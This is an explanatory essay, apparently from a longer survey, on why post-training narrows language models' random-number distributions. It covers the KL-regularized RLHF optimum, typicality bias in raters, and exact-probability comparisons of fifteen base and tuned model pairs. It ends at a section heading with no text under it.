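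In *UnpredictaBench* (2026), tuning can look like a small improvement or a loss, depending on the measure. The benchmark tests whether models can sample from many kinds of distribution, and it includes three pairs of base and tuned models. Its main measure checks whether 100 samples could plausibly have come from the requested distribution, and the tuned model did slightly better on it in all three pairs. But in most cases tuning also made the answers less varied, though the base models sometimes gave values outside the permitted range.

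The request should state the distribution, so that favouring the answers people tend to pick is clearly an error, and sampling should use T = 1 without discarding any tokens. The prompt format is the hardest thing to hold fixed, because no format suits both models equally well. Worked examples are natural for a base model but unusual for a chat assistant, and a chat format is unfamiliar to the base model. Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model's weights, so they gave the tuned model a prompt in the base format. Its average distance from the requested distributions was different in its own chat format. A single format can therefore make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. Running both models in both formats would show how much of the gap comes from the weights and how much from the prompt.

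## The view that tuning sharpens preferences the base model already has

In the Llama 3.1 experiments, 7 was the most common answer from the base models as well as from the tuned ones. West and Potts remark that the bias may therefore begin in the base model and grow during post-training. This suggests a third view, in which post-training exaggerates the base model's preferences instead of erasing them or putting new ones in their place. In its simplest form, the tuned distribution is the base distribution raised to a power:

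p_tuned(y) ∝ p_base(y)^γ, with γ > 1

Here y is an answer, and ∝ means the probabilities still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Raising probabilities to the power γ multiplies every logit gap by γ, so a slight favourite can become a dominant one. If the base model's distribution were uniform, it would stay uniform for any γ.

Most of the support for this view comes from the mathematics of preference training. If a base model and its tuned version both choose 7 most often, that is only weak evidence. Their probabilities for every other number could still differ, and because people also like 7, the tuning data could have introduced the same preference independently.

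### What preference training aims for

For a single prompt, RLHF tries to maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty:

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / p_base(y))

where r(y) is the reward for reply y and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier η, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to p(y) to zero gives

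r(y) − β [ln(p(y) / p_base(y)) + 1] + η = 0

Rearranged, ln(p(y) / p_base(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every reply. Taking exponentials gives the optimum:

p*(y) = p_base(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO has the same optimum, because Rafailov and colleagues derived the method from this formula.

RLHF usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, so p_base in the formula is strictly the distribution just before preference training. The formula applies to the original base model only if supervised fine-tuning left that model's preferences mostly unchanged.

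Z cancels when we compare two answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the comparison as

ln(p*(a) / p*(b)) = ln(p_base(a) / p_base(b)) + (r(a) − r(b)) / β

They conclude that correct optimisation should often produce collapse, because the usual settings make the optimal distribution itself very concentrated. Whether this applies to random numbers depends on the rewards.

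### Equal and unequal rewards

A single reply of 7 is no better than a single reply of 4. If every valid number earns the same reward, the last term in the comparison is zero and the ratios between valid numbers stay the same, whatever β is. Training would still move probability from invalid replies to valid ones. A base model that gave a valid number 60 percent of the time might end up giving one nearly every time, but if 7 made up 13 percent of its valid answers before training, it would still make up 13 percent afterward.

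If every answer earns the same reward, the optimum is concentrated only if the base model's distribution already was. Tuning a fairly flat base model to the optimum can produce one dominant number only if the rewards differ between answers.

Even a small difference in reward can change the odds greatly. Suppose the reward for 7 is 0.2 higher than for 4 and β is 0.05. This adds 0.2/0.05 = 4 nats to the log-odds of 7 against 4, which multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55. Halving β doubles the added term to 8 nats and multiplies the original odds by nearly 3,000. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example, with a reward difference of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. If the two answers started equally likely, the one with the higher reward becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

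*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) starts from the same optimum but concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because the exponential is never zero and so every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. That is true, but no user will ever see an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more useful description, in which maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning.

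Unequal rewards can explain why one answer dominates, but that answer need not be the base model's most likely one. A reward model is a neural network and may well score 4 and 7 slightly differently by accident. If the base model is 1.35 times as likely to answer 7 as 4, the gap in log probability is 0.30 nats. At a β of 0.05, the two answers become equally likely after tuning if the reward for 4 is 0.015 higher than the reward for 7, and any larger difference makes 4 more likely. Accidental reward differences would therefore tend to produce dominant answers that have little to do with the base model's preferences. Training sharpens the base distribution only if the reward rises with the base model's probabilities.

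### A preference for typical text

There is a reason why it might. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate replies favour familiar, predictable text, which they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research showing that people come to like things they have met often, and that people judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process. As a measure of typicality they use the base model's log-probability, so the reward becomes

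r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln p_base(y)

where r_true(y) is how well the reply does its job and α is the strength of the bias. (Their version also has a noise term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels.) Putting this reward into the optimum turns exp(α ln p_base(y) / β) into p_base(y)^(α/β), which combines with the p_base(y) already there:

p*(y) ∝ p_base(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β)

When all valid numbers are equally good answers, the last factor cancels, leaving the base distribution raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β. The bias then acts as a tiebreaker between these answers.

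The table shows how this changes the answers of a hypothetical base model that is asked for a number from 1 to 10, assuming a β of 0.05. The base model is 1.35 times as likely to answer 7 as each of the other nine numbers.

| Exponent γ | Bias α | Odds of 7 against any other number | Probability of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.35 to 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.8 to 1 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 4.5 to 1 | 33% |
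| 10 | 0.45 | 20 to 1 | 69% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 404 to 1 | 98% |

Even a weak preference among raters is enough to produce these figures. At γ = 10, the reward for 7 exceeds the reward for any other number by 0.45 × 0.30, or 0.135. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use to convert reward differences into the probability that a rater prefers one reply, this means that raters choose 7 in about 53 percent of comparisons. Such a small preference would be hard to notice in the ratings, yet the optimum gives 7 more than two thirds of the probability.

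### The evidence for typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each reply separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the reply with the higher log-likelihood under a base model more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A reply that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42 to 47 percent higher odds of being rated more helpful. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

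They also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. The preferred reply was the more typical one 54 to 62 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings and a better reply may also be more typical. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of the four datasets, so that result doesn't measure human taste.

The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters tend to rate more typical replies higher, but equally correct replies can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised reply may be both more likely under a base model and more helpful.

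A bigger problem is that the exponent implied by this estimate depends on the length of the reply. Zhang and colleagues averaged the log-likelihood over the tokens of each reply, but their formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For a 200-token reply, the total is 200 times the average, so an α of 0.57 for the average corresponds to about 0.003 for the total. With β at 0.05, the exponent is then only 1.06. For a one-token reply, the average and the total are the same, so the exponent is 12.4. An exponent that large could easily explain why a tuned model strongly favours one number, but using it assumes that raters compare bare numbers the way they compare long replies, which the HelpSteer experiment cannot establish. Preference datasets also probably contain few requests for random numbers, so most of the sharpening would have to carry over from other prompts.

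Another of their experiments bears on whether tuning destroys the base model's information. They asked tuned models to name a US state and kept getting the same few, such as California and Texas. They then asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list states with a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, the stated probabilities came close to the frequencies of state names in a public collection of pretraining text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. The tuned model evidently still had information about how common each answer was. This is weak evidence for sharpening over erasure, since a model can store such frequencies as facts without using them when it picks a state.

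### Collapse when the rewards are equal

GX-Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment very close to the random-number question. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, to produce a uniformly random integer, either 1 or 2. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. According to the ratio formula, the optimum has the same balance between 1 and 2 as the starting model.

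The training did not preserve that balance. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one run with the ordinary reward ended up giving only one of the two answers. In most runs that answer was 1, which the base model already favoured.

Since the rewards were equal, neither typicality bias nor any other reward difference can explain this, and the optimum can't either. The cause must be how training moves through the possible distributions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified version of reinforcement learning in which every correct answer earns the same reward and there is no KL penalty. If one correct answer starts out more likely than the others, it ends up with all the probability. An intuitive explanation is that the model produces this answer more often, so training reinforces it more often, which makes it more likely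 still.

The analysis doesn't exactly cover the Qwen runs because they had a KL penalty, though a weak one. The two results suggest that an answer the base model slightly favours can come to dominate even if raters are perfectly neutral. They support the broad idea of sharpening more than they support the power formula, which would apply a single exponent to every answer. The runs that did not settle on 1 suggest that chance can override a base model's preference.

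GX-Chen and colleagues were able to prevent the collapse by changing the rewards. They gave correct answers a bonus that was larger the less likely the starting model had made them, and many runs then learned to produce 1 and 2 almost equally often. The optimum shows why a bonus of this kind is necessary. To make the tuned model match a target distribution q, the reward has to be

r(y) = β ln(q(y) / p_base(y)) + constant

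For a uniform target, q(y) is the same for every number, and the reward reduces to −β ln p_base(y) plus a constant. Numbers that are less likely under the base model get higher rewards, which is the reverse of typicality bias, with α equal to −β and an exponent of 0. A reward that is equal for all numbers would instead leave the base model's uneven distribution unchanged.

### What supervised fine-tuning aims for

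Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining rather than a reward, so the loss is lowest when the model matches how often each answer appears in the example replies. If the examples include 100 replies to the same request for a random number and 40 of them are 7, the best probability for 7 is 0.4, whether the base model gave it 0.1 or 0.6. Nothing in this loss raises the base distribution to a power. Evenly spread examples would make the model's distribution more uniform, and examples that favoured 4 would change the ranking of the answers.

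The result therefore depends on where the examples come from. People who write them by hand will probably use 7 too often. If developers generate replies with a model and keep the ones that score best, fine-tuning on those replies can pass on the effects of the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning on samples from the RLHF optimum moves a model towards that optimum, and suggest that filtering for high-reward replies approximates this. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 in roughly this way, on highly rated replies.

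If the tuning data contain one request for a random number and the reply is 7, the loss on that request is lowest when the model gives 7 a probability of 1. A single example can't show that other numbers were just as acceptable, and training on it repeatedly pushes the probability of 7 higher. To teach a distribution, developers would need many examples of the same request with different answers.

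### Two predictions

Raising probabilities to a positive power never changes their order, so if tuning does this to the base distribution, the tuned model should keep the base model's ranking of the answers. For example, if the base model ranks 7 first, 3 second and 8 third, the tuned model should too. If tuning replaced the base model's preferences, the two rankings could be unrelated. Janus thought they were, but only from looking at plots. A result from Jang and colleagues fits the sharpening view better. When they told gpt-4o not to pick 42, it mostly picked 37, as it might if 37 were next in a sharpened ranking, but the prompt had also changed. Ansari's exact probabilities for matched pairs of models allow a direct test.

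The power formula also predicts that sampling the tuned model at a temperature equal to the exponent will restore the base distribution. Dividing the logits by T raises the probabilities to the power 1/T, so at T = γ the two powers cancel:

(p_base(y)^γ)^(1/γ) = p_base(y)

In the example with an exponent of 10, sampling at T = 10 would turn odds of 20 to 1 back into 1.35 to 1. Recovering the base model's distribution this way is a stricter requirement than an unchanged ranking, because a single temperature has to correct every gap. Suppose that in the base model 7 leads 3 by 0.1 nats and 3 leads 4 by 0.2, while in the tuned model the gaps are 2 nats and 1 nat. The ranking is the same, but the first gap needs a temperature of 20 and the second a temperature of 5.

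*Generative AI mode collapse*, an online essay, claims that temperature becomes useless after preference tuning because the distribution is the same at all temperatures. If the sharpening view is right, a high enough temperature should instead restore the base model's spread. Researchers can check this by sampling the tuned model at a range of temperatures.

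## Fifteen matched pairs measured exactly

A base model's probabilities for different numbers are often so close that a few hundred sampled replies cannot show which number is most likely. Ansari instead calculated the probability of every answer. The study asked 18 lines of openly available models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, for a number from 1 up to 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100. The results bear on disputes over whether tuned models still spread their probability less evenly than base models in a fairer comparison, and whether they favour the same numbers as the base models.

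### How Ansari calculated the probabilities

Ansari always requested a random integer between 1 and N and told the model to reply with only the number. To find the probability of 17, Ansari ran the prompt followed by "17" through the model and multiplied the probabilities of each token in the answer, given everything before it. Many tokenisers have one token for "17" and another for "17" with a space in front, and the two can have very different probabilities, so Ansari added them.

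There is a complication, because a reply that begins with 1 could turn out to be 1, 17 or 100. Ansari therefore also multiplied by the probability that the model stops straight after the number:

P(n) = Σ P(v | prompt) × P(stop | prompt, v)

Here v stands for each spelling of the number n. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit and has a 0.40 probability of starting with 1. If it then has a 0.05 probability of stopping, the answer 1 has a probability of 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. If it has a 0.50 probability of writing 7 after the 1, and a 0.99 probability of stopping after that, the answer 17 has a probability of 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.99, or about 0.20. Without the stop factor, the answer 1 would get the full 0.40, most of which belongs to longer numbers.

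The calculation treated an answer as finished when the model produced an end marker or a line break. Base models naturally end an answer with a line break, but a chat model might continue on the next line, so the calculation could count some unfinished chat replies as complete. Ansari did not repeat it without the line break. The method also leaves out unusual ways of splitting a number into tokens, such as "1" and "7" in a model that normally uses one token for 17, so the calculated probabilities may be slightly too low.

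The valid mass is the probability that the model gives a permitted number and then stops, calculated by summing P(n) over all permitted numbers. Ansari divided each P(n) by the valid mass to get the distribution among valid replies, then measured how far it was from uniform. The main comparisons leave out any model with a valid mass below 0.10, such as the base version of Mistral-7B. Its TV from uniform at 1 to 30 was 0.061, lower than that of any model Ansari kept, but its valid mass was 0.027, so the TV describes fewer than 3 replies in 100.

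Base and tuned models needed different prompts. The prompt for base models contained two worked examples, a request for a number from 1 to 7 with the answer 4 and one for a number from 1 to 12 with the answer 9, followed by the real request and "A:". For the tuned models, Ansari put the request in each model's own chat format and started the reply with "Answer: ", a technique called prefill. Ansari also measured the tuned models without prefill.

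As a check, Ansari sampled 5,000 replies from the tuned Qwen3-0.6B at a temperature of 0.7 without prefill. The model often opened with a word such as "Sure", so only about 720 replies were bare numbers in the range.

| Quantity | Calculated | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Valid mass | 0.150 | 0.144 |
| Probability of 15, the most likely answer | 0.579 | 0.587 |
| TV from uniform | 0.708 | 0.728 |

There were so few valid replies that sampling noise could explain differences of this size. Ansari recommends at least one such check for every model but did only this one, so a tokeniser error in another model could have gone unnoticed.

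### The gap at 1 to 30

Seventeen of the 18 lines had both a base and a tuned checkpoint. The comparison leaves out two of these pairs: Mistral-7B, because its tuned version almost never stopped after the number when Ansari used prefill, and gemma-2-2b, because its tuned version had a valid mass of only 0.026. In each of the other 15 pairs, the tuned model was further from uniform than its base model. The median total variation distance from uniform was 0.196 for the base models and 0.739 for the tuned ones, where the largest possible value for 30 numbers is 0.967.

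The table shows six of the pairs. The last two columns give the entropy as an equivalent number of equally likely answers.

| Model | TV, base | TV, tuned | Modal answer, base | Modal answer, tuned | Equivalent answers, base | Equivalent answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 17 | 17 | 15.4 | 1.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 | 29.1 | 13.4 |
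| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 | 16.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 | 28.8 | 6.5 |
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 | 28.5 | 1.0 |

The two groups overlap. The tuned SmolLM2 was more uniform than five of the base models, including Qwen3-8B, so comparing the models within each pair is more informative than generalizing about base and tuned models. The gap also appears at the other four ranges, where the median TV was between 0.178 and 0.241 for the base models and between 0.680 and 0.842 for the tuned ones.

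Counting invalid replies as errors can reverse a comparison, but it does not in the two pairs where this seemed most likely. SmolLM2 has the smallest gap, and its base model had a valid mass of 0.876. Counting the invalid replies as errors would raise the base model's TV to at most 0.251 (0.876 × 0.145 + 0.124), still below the tuned model's 0.260. The base version of gemma-3-1b gave a valid number only 34 percent of the time. Its TV rises from 0.178 to 0.659 when invalid replies count as errors, but the tuned version's is 0.964.

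Ansari ran many of the models on two computers that differed in hardware and number format. At a temperature of 1, a model's results on the two computers typically differed by a TV of about 0.02, much less than the smallest change in any pair, 0.115. However, gemma-3-4b and the base version of gemma-3-1b gave no valid probabilities on one of the computers, and Ansari did not diagnose why. The study's two largest changes, 0.831 and 0.786, therefore depend on results from a single computer.

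If tuning were equally likely to move a model in either direction, the probability of all 15 pairs moving the same way would be 0.00006. That calculation wrongly treats the pairs as independent. Eight are Alibaba's Qwen models, three are Meta's and two are Google's. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by pruning an 8B model and then used distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba also used distillation to post-train its smaller Qwen3 models. If each of the five developers counts once, the probability is 0.06. The size of the changes is therefore more persuasive than the significance test.

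Jang and colleagues independently found that tuning also tended to move models further from the requested distribution. They compared three pairs on five distributions, some uniform and some not, with 200 calls for each. The average TV rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B, which Ansari had to leave out. The one clear exception was Llama's response to a request for one option 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent, where tuning lowered the TV from 0.15 to 0.02.

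The uneven requests also help show whether a base model spreads its answers in response to the prompt. On the 70/30 request, an even split would have a TV of 0.20. The Mistral and Qwen base models scored much lower, at 0.03 and 0.08, so they were evidently responding to the stated probabilities. On a five-option request for probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, an even split would have a TV of 0.30, and the base models did no better, scoring between 0.30 and 0.36. Part of their success on uniform requests may therefore come from a tendency to spread probability regardless of the prompt.

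### How much the prompts and the choice of models matter

Ansari's base models saw two examples and the tuned models saw none. The examples could have helped the base models by showing that answers vary. They probably don't explain most of the gap, because when Jang and colleagues added demonstrations to gpt-4o's prompt, its average TV fell only from 0.52 to 0.50. That test used a different model and different requests, so its result may not apply to Ansari's pairs, but Jang and colleagues also found a gap when they gave base and tuned weights the same prompt.

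Prefill does not seem to have caused the concentration either. The tuned versions of gemma-3-4b, gemma-3-1b, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B had a TV of at least 0.92 both with and without prefill.

A less obvious weakness is that Ansari asked for a "random" integer without saying that every number should be equally likely, so a base model that favours the numbers people pick is not entirely wrong. West and Potts explicitly asked for a uniform choice and still found that tuned Llama models were further from uniform than their base models, which suggests that Ansari's wording did not cause the gap between base and tuned models.

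Qwen3 can reason before it answers or reply directly. Ansari turned reasoning off in all four Qwen3 pairs, which is a supported setting but not the default. With reasoning on, the model would write a different chain of thought each time, and the final numbers might vary more. The other 11 pairs also became less uniform, so the overall finding does not depend on Qwen3.

None of the models has more than 8 billion parameters. Companies' most capable models are far larger, and the companies do not reveal those models' full distributions. West and Potts found an effect in the same direction at 70 billion parameters in one model family, which gives some reason to expect it in larger models. Ansari's study is a single-author preprint, but Ansari has released the calculated distributions and the code, so other researchers can check for mistakes.

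The direction of the gap is fairly certain, since it appears with different prompts, different measurement methods and models from five developers. Its exact size in any one pair is less certain because the two models received different prompts.

### The favourite number usually changes

For the range 1 to 30, the most probable answer changed with tuning in 12 of the 15 pairs, so in those pairs tuning did more than sharpen the base model's preferences. The answer stayed the same only for SmolLM2-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B.

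In several base models, the most likely answer is only slightly ahead. The Llama-3.1-8B base model gave 25 a probability of 0.045, not far above the uniform 0.033, so a small change could put another number first. But sharpening should increase even a small lead. The gemma-3-4b base model gave 5 a probability of 0.060 and 17 a probability of 0.031, slightly below the uniform share. Raising these probabilities to any power above 1 would put 17 further behind 5, but after tuning, 17 had a probability of 0.9996.

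Tuning can also remove a base model's strong preference for a particular number. The Qwen3-1.7B base model gave 17 a probability of 0.178, more than five times the uniform share. The tuned model gave 15 a probability of 0.993 and 17 a probability of 0.0004. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of 17 fell from 0.154 to 0.003, and 14 became the most likely answer.

Three of the 15 pairs kept the same favourite, which is no more than chance would produce. The numbers 17 and 15 are common favourites in both groups, so shuffling the tuned favourites at random among the base models would give about 3.5 matches on average. In Ansari's figures, the probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five, and base models that ranked high for 17 were no more likely to have tuned versions that also ranked high. The rank correlation across the 15 pairs is about −0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero with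 so few pairs.

Results for smaller ranges seem to support sharpening more. Between 1 and 5, the most likely answer was 3 for 13 of 16 base models and in 30 of 33 tuned conditions, where a condition is one tuned model either with or without prefill. Between 1 and 10, it was 7 for 11 base models and in 28 tuned conditions. Between 1 and 100, the most common top answer was 50 among base models and 42 among tuned ones, but neither was the top answer in a majority of cases. Base and tuned models may agree on 3 or 7 because so few numbers in a small range seem random, whatever tuning does to the rest of the distribution.

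Ansari concludes that tuning concentrates the distribution, but that the base model's distribution does not predict which number the tuned model will favour. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second needs qualifying because a tuned model's favourite can depend on the prompt format. The tuned Qwen3-1.7B gave 12 a probability of 0.807 without prefill, but gave 15 a probability of 0.993 with it. Some of the differences between base and tuned models could therefore come from the change in format. A stricter test would give both models identical text and compare their full rankings.

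Ansari's results count against the claim that the finished model's distribution is a sharpened copy of the base model's. Preference training alone could still sharpen the distribution it starts from, if supervised fine-tuning had already changed the most likely answer.

### Endpoints, round numbers and odd numbers

Tuned models are more consistent in the numbers they avoid than in the numbers they choose. Ansari divided the probability of each endpoint, 1 and N, by the average probability of the numbers between them. For the range 1 to 30, the median ratio in base models was about 0.32 for 1 and 0.30 for 30. In tuned models, both medians were below 0.0001. For 1 to 5, the ratio in base models was 0.60 for each endpoint, but the tuned medians were still below 0.001.

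Sharpening could produce this pattern, since tuning turned a mild tendency into almost complete avoidance. In at least one exception, the gemma-3-1b base model favoured 30, an endpoint, but the tuned version gave 15 a probability of 0.997. Both example answers in the base prompt were interior numbers, which may also have contributed to the base models' tendency.

Round numbers are harder to explain with the sharpening view. Ansari divided each group's total probability by what a uniform distribution would give it, so 1 means no preference. Both groups in the table exclude the endpoints.

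| Group | Models | 1 to 20 | 1 to 30 | 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10 | Base | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Multiples of 10 | Tuned | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | Base | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| Other multiples of 5 | Tuned | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

The base models gave multiples of 10 about as much probability as a uniform distribution would, and the tuned models gave them almost none. These ratios overstate how much the tuned models avoid round numbers specifically, because when a model puts nearly all its probability on 17, every other number loses probability, round or not. As a rough guide, if a distribution over 1 to 100 has a TV of 0.842, the median for the tuned models, the numbers below their uniform share get at most 0.16 of that share on average.

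The tuned ratio for multiples of 10 at this range rounds to 0.00, well below the yardstick, and the group has nine members, so there is good evidence that tuned models avoid them. The other multiples of 5 have a ratio of 0.16, about what any disfavoured numbers might get, so the evidence that tuned models avoid these in particular is much weaker. At the smaller ranges, the groups contain only one to three numbers, so a single favourite such as 15 can change the result. The endpoint finding passes a similar check because its ratios are thousands of times smaller than the corresponding yardstick.

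The odd-number result is the weakest of the three. A simple count would make tuned models look strongly biased towards odd numbers for reasons unrelated to oddness. Between 1 and 5, for example, the only odd number that is not an endpoint is 3, which is also the usual favourite. Ansari therefore removed the endpoints, all multiples of 5 and each model's favourite, then compared the average probability of the remaining odd numbers with that of the remaining even numbers.

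Between 1 and 100, the median tuned ratio was 2.09, and 27 of 33 conditions favoured odd numbers. Between 1 and 20 and between 1 and 30, the medians were 1.64 and 1.24, but 12 of the 33 conditions favoured even numbers, a split that chance could easily produce. The result for 1 to 100 is also somewhat uncertain. The median fell from 2.09 to 1.20 when Ansari removed each model's three most likely numbers instead of one. Most models also appear twice among the 33 conditions, so the count of 27 is weaker evidence than it would be from 33 separate models. The base models slightly favoured odd numbers between 1 and 100, with a ratio of 1.16, so tuning may have strengthened an existing preference.

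Ansari compares these patterns with Kubovy and Psotka's explanation of why people say 7, which is that endpoints, midpoints, even numbers and multiples of 3 don't seem spontaneous enough. Like the people in this explanation, the tuned models avoid endpoints and, between 1 and 100, prefer odd numbers. They do not clearly avoid midpoints, and the explanation doesn't cover round numbers.

The post-training data may reflect human habits about which numbers look random. Ansari did not test this, saying that the post-training data are not public for any of the models measured, but some of these data are public. Ben Allal and colleagues released SmolTalk, the instruction-following dataset they created for SmolLM2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) documents the data that the Allen Institute for AI released for all three post-training stages of OLMo 2. Researchers could search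 both releases for requests for random numbers and check whether the example answers avoid endpoints and multiples of 10.

### Instruction data inside base models

Four of the 15 base models had a TV above 0.35 for the range 1 to 30: Qwen2.5-0.5B at 0.360, Qwen3-1.7B at 0.445, Qwen3-8B at 0.475 and Qwen2.5-1.5B at 0.498. All four come from Alibaba. One possible explanation is that their pretraining data already contained instructions and answers, so they were partly tuned before post-training.

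Alibaba used such data. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, its Qwen2.5 models produced trillions of tokens of text for Qwen3's pretraining, including question-answering and instructions. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says that instruction-tuned Qwen2 models also generated pretraining text, which a reward model helped to filter. If tuned models with narrow preferences wrote some of this text, a base model could learn those preferences by learning to predict it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) adds behavioural evidence, finding that all the Qwen2.5 base models it tested could work as chat models without a chat format.

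Other base models from the same families do not fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B had a TV of only 0.110, although Alibaba describes a single pretraining dataset for the series. All the Qwen3 models also share their pretraining data, yet Qwen3-4B had a TV of 0.196 and Qwen3-8B 0.475. Something besides the data must contribute. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, because the larger model was more uniform in the Qwen2.5 comparison but less uniform in the Qwen3 comparison. Ansari measured Qwen3-8B on only one computer, so that measurement is worth repeating before relying on it heavily.

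OLMo-2-7B is a stronger counterexample. Its base model was the most uniform in the study, with a TV of 0.063, even though its pretraining included plenty of instruction data. Walsh and colleagues ended pretraining with a mixture that was 16.6 percent Flan, a large collection of tasks written as instructions, and 2.5 percent questions and answers from Stack Exchange. They ran this stage three times, on 50 billion tokens each time, and averaged the resulting models. SmolLM2's pretraining also included instruction-following data, and its base model had a TV of 0.145. Instruction data alone is therefore not enough to make a base model uneven.

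The kind of instruction data could still matter. Flan consists largely of existing language tasks with set answers, so a model may learn little from it about how an assistant picks a number. It could learn much more from conversations written by a tuned model. Jang and colleagues provide a partial control with Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba trained on trillions more tokens, which Jang and colleagues describe as non-instruction data. Its average TV on their five distributions was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned one. This suggests that more pretraining alone does not narrow the distribution, but the comparison does not test the effect of adding instruction data.

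Developers continue to mix instruction data into base-model training. In *Olmo 3* (2025), 5 percent of the data for the base model's final training stages is Flan, and another 1.1 percent comes from the supervised fine-tuning data for Tulu 3. Such a base checkpoint has already been trained on some of the material that developers once saved for post-training, so it is a less clean baseline for before-and-after comparisons. Walsh and colleagues released thousands of intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 2, so researchers could test the effect directly by asking the model for random numbers just before and just after the stage that introduced the instruction data.

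## Which part of post-training narrows the distribution

Ansari measured only the first and last checkpoints of each model line, so the results cannot show which stage of post-training narrowed the distribution. Jang and colleagues tested one model after every stage of its post-training, and they also built models partway between a base checkpoint and its tuned version.

### Five requests with stated probabilities

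These experiments all use the same five requests, with 200 calls per request at T = 1 and no tokens excluded. The table gives the total variation distance from the requested distribution for two of the three model families. It also gives the distance for two imaginary models, one that spreads its answers evenly whatever the stated probabilities are, and one that always gives the answer with the highest requested probability.

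| Requested probabilities | Even spread | Single answer | Llama-3.1-8B, base → tuned | Mistral-7B, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, equally likely | 0 | 0.80 | 0.11 → 0.45 | 0.15 → 0.40 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 → 0.41 | 0.11 → 0.34 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.30 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.33 → 0.35 | 0.37 → 0.73 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.32 → 0.49 |
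| Average | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.19 → 0.34 | 0.20 → 0.45 |

The third family is Qwen2.5-7B. On all five requests, the tuned model's score matches the single-answer column to two decimal places, as it would if the model always gave the same reply to a given request.

The base models' averages are less impressive than they look, because none is clearly better than the even-spread model's, which would be 0.18, or about 0.20 with sampling noise. The base models did respond somewhat to the stated probabilities, both on the 0.7 and 0.3 request and on the two-peaked one, where all three beat an even spread. But every base model had a TV of at least 0.30 on both uneven five-way requests, well above the 0.20 that Jang and colleagues count as failure. A base model can fail these two requests by spreading probability too evenly, whereas the tuned Qwen2.5 fails them by concentrating it too much, so Jang and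 colleagues' conclusion that tuning amplifies an existing tendency doesn't quite follow.

Of the model families, Mistral provides the most information about the cause. According to Jang and colleagues, its public description mentions supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF, yet its average more than doubled. Preference training is therefore not necessary for the effect, which agrees with the earlier comparison of LLaMA and Alpaca.

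None of the three model families is a clean test of RLHF, so they cannot settle the question left open by the comparison of text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003. Llama-3.1 has the smallest gap of the three, and Jang and colleagues label it "RLHF-based", but this does not show that RLHF narrows the distribution less than supervised fine-tuning. The label is loose, because Meta's recipe, as West and Potts describe it, uses DPO and rejection sampling but no reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5's recipe also includes DPO.

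### One stage at a time

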